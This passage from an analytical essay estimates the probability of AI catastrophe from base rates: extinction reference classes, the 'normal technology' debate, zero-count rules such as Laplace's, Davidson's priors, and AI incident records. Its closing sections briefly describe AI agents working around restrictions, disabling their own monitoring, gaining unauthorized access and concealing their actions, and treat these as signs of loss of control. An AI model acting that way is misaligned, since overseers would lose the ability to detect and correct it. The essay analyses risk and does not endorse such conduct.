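He then averaged the classes, using weights he chose by judgement. The arrival of a more intelligent species got the most weight, known extinction threats came next, and the other classes got far less. He reported two kinds of average, which can differ greatly. Suppose one class gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.001%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. The geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude, is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced each zero with the next lowest estimate. One of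 his entries, an upper bound on the yearly chance that the vacuum of space collapses, is 10⁻⁶⁶⁰, which would have had much the same effect as a zero.

The right average depends on what the weights mean. If a weight of 50% means a 50% chance that the rate in that class applies to AI, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense when several people have made noisy estimates of the same quantity. These classes are more like rival hypotheses about what AI resembles, so the arithmetic mean seems better here, even though it lets one class with a high rate largely determine the answer.

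### What each class gives

These are Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures for human extinction:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
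| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

Researchers have at least some data on known extinction threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks. For example, extrapolating from past biological attacks gives a chance of about 1 in 90,000 that a biological terrorist attack kills eight billion people. Freitas-Groff thinks this class of threats probably gives too low a figure for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal might do it deliberately.

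To get his figures for earlier inventions, he combined a prior that starts at 50% with a count of zero, since no invention has caused human extinction. The result then depends only on how many past inventions would have looked threatening when they were new. His estimates range from 6.3%, which corresponds to about 7 such inventions, to 0.6%, which corresponds to about 81. He suggests treating these numbers as an upper bound, because they ignore everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived.

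He puts little trust in the last two classes. AI systems had killed so few people by 2023 that no statistical distribution he tried fitted the data. That row of the table also contains an error, because the average is higher than the highest estimate. His yearly figures imply a maximum of about 0.5%. For product defects, the highest figure is the share of car models recalled within fifty years of production and the lowest is a rough chance of dying from recalled meat, neither of which is much like the end of humanity.

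States and corporations appear only in the figures for takeover. Freitas-Groff treats them as superhuman intelligences because they combine the minds of many people, and asks how much they control. Government spending in the United States is about 44% of national output, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. After adjusting for the time such control might take, he gets averages of 20% and 29% for this class. Across all the classes, AI's share of control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%, far above the figures for extinction. But governments consist of people and spend much of their money on people, so their share of the economy is weak evidence of how much an independent AI would take from humanity.

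### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff does not show exactly how he reached the two ends of his range, but his tables show what each end requires. After humans spread around the world, about 67% of the genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals died out. He noted that only one of the four living genera of great apes, our own, has caused widespread extinctions. Dividing 67% by four gives 16.8%, or about 1 in 6.

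Estimates at the low end depend on using the geometric mean and putting heavy weight on known extinction threats. Weighting those threats equally with the arrival of a more capable species gives a geometric mean of about 1 in 7,200. His fifty-year averages across all the classes are 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.03% by the geometric mean, so the choice of average changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

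Dividing by the number of ape genera matters just as much. If all 72 genera of primates count as intelligent, 67% becomes 0.9%. If only humans count, it stays at 67%, four times the top of his published range. Dividing treats the arrival of AI like the arrival of an ape or a monkey picked at random. One argument for this is that greater intelligence has not usually given one species power over another. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. But humans gained their power through language, tools and knowledge built up over generations, and a superhuman AI would start with all of these. If such a system escaped human control, humans would be a closer precedent than gorillas. Freitas-Groff accepts that the exceptional species is probably also the most intelligent, so his adjusted figures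 could be too low.

### The arrival of humans

Few people dispute that the late-Quaternary extinctions of large animals were severe. Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). Mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats all disappeared, but very few mammals weighing one to nine kilograms did. Losses were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, heavier in northern Eurasia, heavier still in the Americas, and almost total in Australasia.

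Freitas-Groff puts the losses at 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and at 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside earlier humans for much longer. He compares this with the worry that AI might improve too quickly for people to adapt. The comparison is suggestive, but the continents also differed in climate and wildlife.

Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about what caused the extinctions of large animals. Svenning and colleagues think the evidence strongly favours humans. Large animals flourished for at least 30 million years, through many changes of climate, then disappeared at different times in different regions. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, reached the same conclusion by comparing countries. Bergman, Pedersen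 and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found that surviving large species also declined as humans spread. Svenning is a co-author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 dated fossils and also rejected climate as the main cause there.

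The evidence from North America is more mixed. In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel (2018) used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in human and animal numbers. They linked three cases of extinction to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) analysed the same data with another method and found that animal numbers followed the climate and were unrelated to human numbers. Critics objected that nobody has accurate population measures for the period, but Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) stood by their result in a reply. If the critics are right, these data provide little evidence about either cause.

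This dispute matters less for AI than the choice of comparison group. If climate caused half of the losses, the 67% would fall to about 34%, whereas dividing by 72 primate genera instead of four ape genera lowers the estimate eighteenfold. A more serious problem is that the record contains hundreds of extinct species but only one that caused such losses. Humans reached several continents separately, which gives a few partly independent trials, but that is still very little evidence about what newly dominant intelligences usually do.

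We also have to decide which animals resemble people. Large animals were vulnerable mainly because they bred slowly and lived in small populations. People breed slowly too, but there are eight billion of us, spread across every continent. Neanderthals and other extinct humans may be a closer match, since they lived much as our ancestors did. But researchers disagree about how many of those species died out because of us, and some interbred with our ancestors.

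Several differences suggest a lower risk from AI. People train AI systems, test them and decide where to use them, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. AI systems also need people to maintain their power stations and chip factories, at least at first. People can also recognise a threat and organise against it. Other differences suggest a higher risk. The Australian animals disappeared about 13,500 years after humans arrived, while software can be copied in minutes and may act much faster than people. To account for speed, Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species, and half to an assumption that measures time by the amount of computation.

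Freitas-Groff thinks the biological causes of extinction involve a species expanding and using resources without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same, even though it would not need to hunt people for food. That depends on whether AI systems would have such aims and whether people could restrain them. Unlike in the Swedish nuclear case, the differences here could make the risk from AI either higher or lower, so the extinction record gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for it.

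### AI as a normal technology

Many people see a choice between two reference classes. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), for instance, discussed whether AI is a new species or something closer to past revolutionary technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

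Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how earlier technologies spread. After inventors find a new method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage can only go so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if its abilities improve quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm comes from using AI rather than from developing it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They also think people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals.

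No general-purpose technology has caused an existential catastrophe, but there have been too few to rule out a risk of several per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without offering a base rate or any other probabilities. Someone could agree with them that AI will most likely spread as electricity did and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

They also say that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A reader who gives that view a 90% chance of being right, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it is wrong, should put the overall risk at 2% or more.

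The slow adoption of past technologies such as electricity is good evidence about AI's effects on productivity and jobs, because obstacles such as training and regulation will also affect AI. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe. A terrorist group could misuse an AI system long before most companies had reorganised around it, and a system acting against its developer's wishes would not need customers to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving itself. The history of electricity cannot settle this causal argument.

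In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that obstacles outside the technology would keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and so speed up their own progress, from leading to superintelligence. They gave it more attention when they restated their position in 2026. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The new version of their position is easier to test because they have named in advance a development that could take AI out of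 the class of normal technologies.

Critics think AI already differs from earlier technologies in the most important way. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems, and sees no reason why it would not. People decided what electricity would power, so if theahura is right, earlier technologies are a poor guide to what happens when people no longer make the decisions. But AI could match every human ability and still operate under human control, so this argument does not show that catastrophe is likely. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which, even if correct, has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

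### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and they have always been wrong. Some conclude that warnings about AI should be treated the same way. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) makes a milder version of this point, saying that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate about once a year since 2023, in familiar terms. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s.

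A false prediction is evidence about the person or method that made it, but about the danger itself only in special cases. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the owner has good reason to ignore it, but the house is no less likely to burn down than it would be with no alarm.

Suppose someone's other evidence suggests a 2% risk of catastrophe. If people would issue warnings with 90% probability when a danger is real and 60% probability when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and hearing a warning raises the estimate to about 3%. If people would issue warnings just as often either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. A long history of false alarms can bring the ratio close to 1. A warning would lower the estimate below 2% only if warnings were more common when there is no danger than when there is, which is hard to believe. The record of failed prophecies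 is therefore a good reason not to be alarmed by warnings alone, but it cannot show that the risk is small.

Every prediction of human extinction that anyone can check has failed, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. This would be true however dangerous the world had been. Warnings of smaller disasters make a fairer reference class, and some of those came true. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its boosters fail. Other warnings may look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out.

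A failed prediction does count against a warning of danger when both follow from the same theory. If a theory implies that a certain AI system will probably cause a disaster within a year, and the year passes without one, the theory and its other warnings become less credible. Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence closer to this kind. They say that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo predicted AI's technical progress with eerie accuracy but was largely wrong about its effects on society, as he later conceded. They also wrote in 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had expected. These cases are a reason to doubt detailed forecasts of how society will respond to AI, including reassuring ones. They are much weaker evidence about systems that people could not control, since nobody was predicting such systems for those years.

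### Do any of these classes bear on AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), reject using past events to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue that a forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the one that will produce the new case. The similarity is high for coin tosses and lower for car accidents, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. It is lower still for political crises such as Greece's possible exit from the euro, and even lower for extinction from AI. The main uncertainties, they say, are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and they see no evidence about either in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents.

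They contrast AI with asteroids, which have not caused a catastrophe in human history either. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Physics and data from nuclear tests then give the size at which dust from an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable law connecting small AI accidents to large ones. Freitas-Groff's failed attempt to fit a distribution to AI incidents supports this point.

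The objection is right about the first uncertainty, whether superintelligent AI will arrive. None of the classes includes attempts to build it, and direct evidence about AI progress is far more useful. The objection is also mostly right about the second, whether AI will escape control. The extinction record shows what happened to animals that never controlled humans, so at best it is evidence about what might happen after people lose control of AI. The 67% figure is therefore a probability of catastrophe from AI only if one already assumes that AI will arrive and escape control.

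Freitas-Groff replies that a set of conflicting classes is still useful, because some are more plausible than others and one can see which of them a high or low estimate has to rely on. For instance, he points out that the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. This answers the complaint that people will simply argue from their favourite classes, but it offers less than a base rate normally would, since the classes can show where two people disagree without showing who is right. The spread of his estimates is also not a margin of error, because he did not draw the classes at random from all the possible ones, and another researcher could have lowered every average by adding ten more natural disasters.

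Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to low estimates. If no past cases justify a figure of 10%, none justify 0.01% either. One reader asked under their essay how they could then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. This is a defensible political principle about what a government must justify before it acts, but it does not reduce the danger. They also rely on past technologies when they predict that AI will spread slowly. This is consistent, because they object to numerical estimates rather than to learning from history, and because the causes of slow adoption plausibly still operate. But the slow spread of past technologies is no better as evidence about losing control of superintelligent AI than the extinction of mammoths is.

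### Three classes under two sets of weights

Suppose two readers accept Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures and use only three of his classes. The first thinks of AI as a new kind of agent, and gives 70% of the weight to the arrival of a more capable species, 10% to known extinction threats and 20% to earlier inventions. The second thinks of AI as one more hazard, and gives 10% to the species class, 70% to known threats and the same 20% to inventions. By the arithmetic mean, the first reader gets

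0.7 × 6.69% + 0.1 × 0.0054% + 0.2 × 3.94% ≈ 5.5%

and the second gets

0.1 × 6.69% + 0.7 × 0.0054% + 0.2 × 3.94% ≈ 1.5%

If they use his geometric means for each class and combine those geometrically as well, they end up much further apart:

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the arrival of a more capable species | 5.5% | 0.36% |
| Mostly known extinction threats | 1.5% | 0.0045% |

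Changing the weights moves the arithmetic answer by a factor of less than four and the geometric answer by about 80. The highest figure is about 1,200 times the lowest, though both readers used the same classes. More than half of the second reader's 1.5% comes from the class of earlier inventions. That class contains no catastrophes, and its figure depends mainly on the prior. A reader who believes AI is an ordinary hazard may therefore report a risk above 1% because of a statistical convention.

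How a reader treats the human record can matter more than the weights or the type of average. If the first reader replaces the 6.69% with the undivided 67%, the arithmetic mean rises from 5.5% to about 48%. With these three classes and the arithmetic mean, anyone who wants an answer above 10% has to argue for a change like this, which means arguing that AI would act independently and that people could not restrain it. To get an answer below 0.1%, a reader has to put nearly all the weight on known threats, and so argue that AI, like an asteroid, would not kill everyone on purpose.

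## What can be inferred from a catastrophe that has never happened

No invention has caused human extinction, yet Freitas-Groff used a class of earlier inventions to estimate that the risk from a new one is up to 6.3%. He applied one of several standard rules for estimating a probability from a zero count, which is a record in which the outcome has not occurred. The rules' estimates differ only by a small factor. People disagree far more about what counts as a trial, and for AI that choice can change the estimate from negligible to even odds.

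### Rules for a zero count

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of ending in the event. The chance of n safe trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The French mathematician Laplace began by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n safe trials, Bayes' rule weights each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability of the event on the next trial is the weighted average of p:

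∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise and, as the philosopher Norton recounts, turned the answer into a wager. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years before his time, or about 1.8 million days, so the odds that the sun would rise the next day came to about 1.8 million to one.

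The Jeffreys prior puts more of the starting probability close to 0 and 1, because many events either almost never happen or almost always do. This is equivalent to adding half an imaginary event and half an imaginary safe trial to the record, so after n trials without a catastrophe, the estimated probability of one on the next trial is 0.5/(n + 1).

The rule of three gives an upper bound on p instead of an estimate. The bound is the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of no events in n trials, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a certain complication. For a surgeon with 60 such patients, the upper bound on the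 complication rate is 3/60, or 5%.

Here are the results for 80 threatening inventions and no extinction, and for a count of seven:

| Rule | Formula | 80 inventions | 7 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% | 11% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/n | 3.75% | 35% (exact, as 3/n is too rough here) |

Both counts are close to ones that Freitas-Groff used. He reached 81 by listing every invention for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Grouping these into distinct categories left about nine, judging by his figures. For the lowest count, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies could plausibly threaten extinction and applied that share to the past. Switching between 80 and seven changes the answer about tenfold, compared with only twofold for switching between Laplace and Jeffreys.

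*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a town has had no flood, earthquake or factory explosion in 100 years. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% a year for each, and these add up to 9%. But applying the rule to all three kinds of disaster together gives only 3%, because the town has had none of them in 100 years.

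### Why the prior does so much of the work

A clean record is good evidence against high risks but barely helps distinguish between low ones. If each invention had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the probability of 80 safe ones in a row would be about 0.02%. At 5% the probability is 1.7%, at 1% it is 45%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. At one in a million it is over 99.99%. The record therefore favours one in a million over one in a thousand by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, so anyone who prefers the lower figure needs another reason.

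Laplace's starting point also leaves out the possibility, which many people take seriously, that the event cannot happen at all. Suppose someone gives 50% to the view that no invention can cause extinction, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of p, as Laplace did. The record of 80 safe inventions has a probability of 1 on the first view and 1/81 on the second. The probability of the second view therefore falls to 1/82, and the risk from the next invention is 1/82 × 1/82, or about 0.015%. That is 82 times lower than Laplace's answer from the same record. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an adjustment of this kind, and Wagenmakers (2023) says in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that it gives predictions closer to common sense. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* similarly says of the sunrise calculation that, even without modern physics, Laplace should perhaps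 have given extra probability to the sun always rising.

Some people respond by choosing a cautious prior or quoting the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this can backfire when someone uses the figure to make a decision, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If an established operation kills 2% of patients and a new one has killed none of its first 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% for the new operation's death rate. A hospital that compared these two numbers would keep the old operation, even if its surgeons had good reasons to think the new one safer.

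### Counting time instead of trials

Inventions can be counted individually, but many records are stretches of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Both use Laplace's rule to forecast the next ten. The first treats the decade as one trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake. The second treats each year as a trial and gets 48%. Their forecasts differ, despite using the same data, because the first began by assuming a 50% chance of an earthquake per decade and the second by assuming 50% per year.

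Dividing the decade into ever smaller pieces brings the answer to 50%. In general, after T safe years, the chance of at least one event in the next t years is

t / (T + t)

One can also derive this formula directly. If events arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). If we treat all rates as equally likely at the start, the probability of t more safe years after T safe years is ∫e^(−λ(T+t))dλ / ∫e^(−λT)dλ, which equals T/(T + t). The formula gives the same answer in days, years or centuries.

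An estimate from a record with no events still depends on a prior. Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that doesn't depend on the choice of units, but with a zero count it implied that the event would never happen. They fixed this by adding one imaginary event to the record, and they warn that the resulting rule works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the formula puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 100/200,100, or about 0.05%. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided choosing a prior by working out which extinction rates this record of survival rules out. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 (roughly 0.1% per century) would have given humanity a 10% chance of lasting this long, and an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 (roughly 0.7% per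 century) would have given it about one chance in a million. The fossil record suggests a lower risk. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02% per century.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, for example, and show that the risk from them could far exceed the limits. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their weakest limit. A separate question is whether our record of survival is biased, since nobody could have observed extinction.

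### A technology four years old

Chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, have been in wide use for about four years without causing a global catastrophe. With T = 4 and t = 4, the formula gives a 50% chance of one in the next four years, and with t = 100 it gives a 96% chance of one in the next century. It would give the same probabilities for a board game released on the same day, because it uses only the two lengths of time.

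The error comes from the imaginary event that the rule adds to every record. That event hardly matters after 200,000 safe years, but after four it is most of the evidence. The rule in effect gives any new thing about a 50% chance of causing the disaster within a period as long as its safe record so far. After one safe day, it would give a 50% chance of disaster on the second. Sevilla and Erdil say that the formula is unsuitable when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, but the board game shows that it can fail even when the two are equal. The remedy is to start with a sensible estimate of how often such things cause disasters. If this prior is equivalent to 1,000 imaginary safe years, the probability for the next four years becomes 4/(1,000 + 4 + 4), or about 0.4%, and the four real years barely affect it.

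Superhuman AI could not have caused a catastrophe in any year before it existed, whether it would be disastrous or harmless. Each of the 200,000 years that humans survived without it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. Counting those years as trials of the risk from AI would bring the estimate for the next four years down to 0.002%, but it would be like counting the centuries before 1945 as trials of nuclear war.

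Recent years are harder to classify. A year counts as a trial only if some AI system in that year could have caused a catastrophe, through its own actions or someone's misuse. People who worry mainly about engineered pandemics may count some recent years as trials, because a system could help a terrorist without being able to escape human control. For loss of control, it may be better to count each year as a fraction of a trial. If each year's systems had a hundredth of the chance of causing a catastrophe that a superhuman system would have, ten such years would equal a tenth of a trial. Nobody can measure that fraction, but any plausible value leaves the record too short to show that the risk is low.

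### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, faced a similar problem when he estimated how soon researchers would develop AGI. Laplace's rule, with one trial per year since the field began in 1956, implies that they had a 50% chance of succeeding in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely work out so quickly. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of the rule but made four choices explicit:

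- when to start counting
- what counts as a trial
- how probable success was on the first trial
- how many imaginary successes to add, which determines how fast the estimate falls after failures

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one imaginary success, the chance of success within the next k trials, after n failures, is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule sets the first-trial probability at 1/2 (N = 2). After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%.

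To choose that probability, Davidson looked at comparable efforts. He derived values between 1/3,000 and 1/50 from 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. He thought the value should be below 1/130 because technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare. Notable mathematical conjectures had a chance of about 1 in 170 of being solved in any given year. The conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

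The estimate rose when he defined a trial differently. Computing power and the number of researchers were growing fast, so counting them gives more trials in each future year. With his central values, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence of how close AI was to AGI, so these figures are a starting point from 2021 and are of little use for estimating AGI timelines today.

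A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong summary of Davidson's method, objected that there is no clear "first trial" and that its probability could not be related to the success of all later trials. Davidson answers the first objection well. One can choose the first-trial probability so that, say, the chance of success in the first 20 years is 10%, and then it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The second objection is more serious, because the chance of success surely changes as a field matures. Davidson compared his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The two approaches gave very different results for the early years, but after a few decades their annual probabilities were within a factor of two of each other.

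### From timelines to catastrophe

Using this method for catastrophe would mean changing nearly every input. Counting would have to start when AI systems first became able to cause a catastrophe, which may have been recently or may not have happened yet, and earlier years would add no trials. For AGI, Davidson could give earlier centuries some weight because older technical progress was arguably part of the same effort. When he started from 5000 BC and weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials.

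A trial would also have to be defined differently. Researchers are trying to build AGI, so a year of work is an attempt that might succeed. Very few people are trying to cause a catastrophe, so a trial would have to be an exposure to danger, such as a year in which highly capable systems are in use or the release of a more capable one. The comparable efforts would then be attempts to handle dangerous technologies safely, such as running nuclear reactors or studying deadly viruses. These have led to accidents, but none was a global catastrophe, so the first-trial probability would itself have to come from a zero count or from extrapolation.

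With no trials yet, the answer depends almost entirely on that probability. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe in the first year of superhuman AI at 1 in 200. With one imaginary catastrophe in the prior, the formula gives 10/209, or 4.8%, for the first ten years. Five safe years would lower the figure for the following ten years only to 4.7%. A forecaster who starts from 1 in 2,000 gets 0.5% for the first ten years. Both forecasters would still have to multiply their results by the probability that such systems arrive.

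The assumption of a constant chance per trial is also harder to defend for catastrophe than for AGI. Later systems may be more dangerous because they are more capable, or safer because people have learned from early accidents. Davidson could argue that the details would not change his AGI results much, but one of the main disagreements about catastrophe is whether danger grows faster than control.

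### Extrapolating from smaller events

A record with no catastrophes may still contain many smaller events from which we can extrapolate, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about every 6 million. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur compounds to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about every 15 million years, a chance of roughly 1 in 150,000 per century. If we had known only that no such impact occurred in 5,000 years of recorded history, the zero-count formula would have given a chance of 2% per century, about 3,000 times as high.

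The method works because the same process brings both small and large asteroids to Earth, and because astronomers know the physics of impact. They can also look for the objects that might hit us. According to figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, which Freitas-Groff uses, the chance that an asteroid over 10 km across will hit Earth this century is about a hundred times lower than in an average century, because surveys have found most of the large ones and none of those is on course to hit.

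Even natural hazards do not always give such clear answers. Two studies cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the average interval between eruptions of 1,000 cubic kilometres at 1.1 million years and at 17,000 years. Human disasters are even harder to draw conclusions from. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year, and gives a rate of 0.2% a year for events that killed 10%. The second rate implies only about one event in the whole period. If another tenfold increase in size made events ten times rarer again, the chance of an event that killed everyone would be 0.02% a year, and humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Extinction must therefore be rarer than this pattern implies, probably because the last survivors of a war or plague are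 much harder to reach than the first victims. An AI system that was trying to kill everyone might not face the same limit, but the historical data contain no such case.

### AI incidents as a series

Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from accidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that goes back to 1982. He fitted several standard curves to the number of deaths and used each to estimate the yearly chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. The normal and lognormal curves, in which very large events are extremely rare, gave zero. The Pareto curve, which allows for much larger events, gave 1 in 43,000 if he counted only deaths that AI caused directly, and 1 in 10,000 if he also counted indirect deaths and people who suffered repression. None of the curves matched the data, so the results depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

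He had similar trouble choosing which companies to count. About 11% of major AI companies had reported a "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted a country's interests. Among all AI companies founded since 1982, the share was 0.03%.

Laboratories and public bodies disclosed more incidents in 2025 and 2026, but researchers can extrapolate from them usefully only if the entries are comparable. The number of published incidents depends on how many occur, how many someone notices and how many of those the organisation chooses to publish. If a laboratory reports five incidents one year and twenty the next, its systems may have become more dangerous, or it may have started to monitor them properly. The most careful laboratory can therefore report the most incidents. Astronomers also miss most small asteroids, but they can calculate what share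 they miss. Nobody can yet do this for AI incidents, and the hardest ones to detect, in which a system conceals what it has done, are among the most relevant to loss of control.

The systems also change too quickly to form a stable series. A company may replace a model within months and give its successor new tools and longer tasks. If incidents triple while use grows tenfold, the rate per task has fallen by 70%, although the total danger may still have risen. Without figures for use, a count of incidents does not show whether the technology is improving or deteriorating. Common definitions and mandatory reporting would help, as they have in aviation.

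Better reporting would not settle whether small failures and loss of control belong on the same scale. When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or works around a restriction, the harm usually stays small because people notice and stop it. Loss of control means that they no longer can. A thousand contained incidents are evidence of how often systems misbehave and how well containment works against systems of that ability, but not of how well it would work against a system much better at avoiding detection. Crashes caused by self-driving cars are even weaker evidence, since more crashes of the same kind would never add up to a loss of control.

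Some incidents share causes with the larger danger. If a system disables its own monitoring or gains unauthorized access, it has taken a step that a loss of control would probably involve. It is better to treat such an incident as evidence about that step than as a small catastrophe from which to extrapolate. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing at least one such incident in a year if advanced systems will be very hard to control, and a 30% chance if they will not. The likelihood ratio is three, so someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that they will be very hard to control should raise it to 25%. A second incident involving the same model and the same flaw would add little, because it is not independent of the first. A year of thorough monitoring without any such incident would have a likelihood ratio of one to seven and lower the 10% to about 1.6%.

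## Survival as evidence and the bias of being alive to observe it

Humanity's long survival may be weaker evidence than it seems that extinction is unlikely in any given century. Some researchers conclude that it is little or no evidence of this, because they suspect an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them.

### Ten safe centuries

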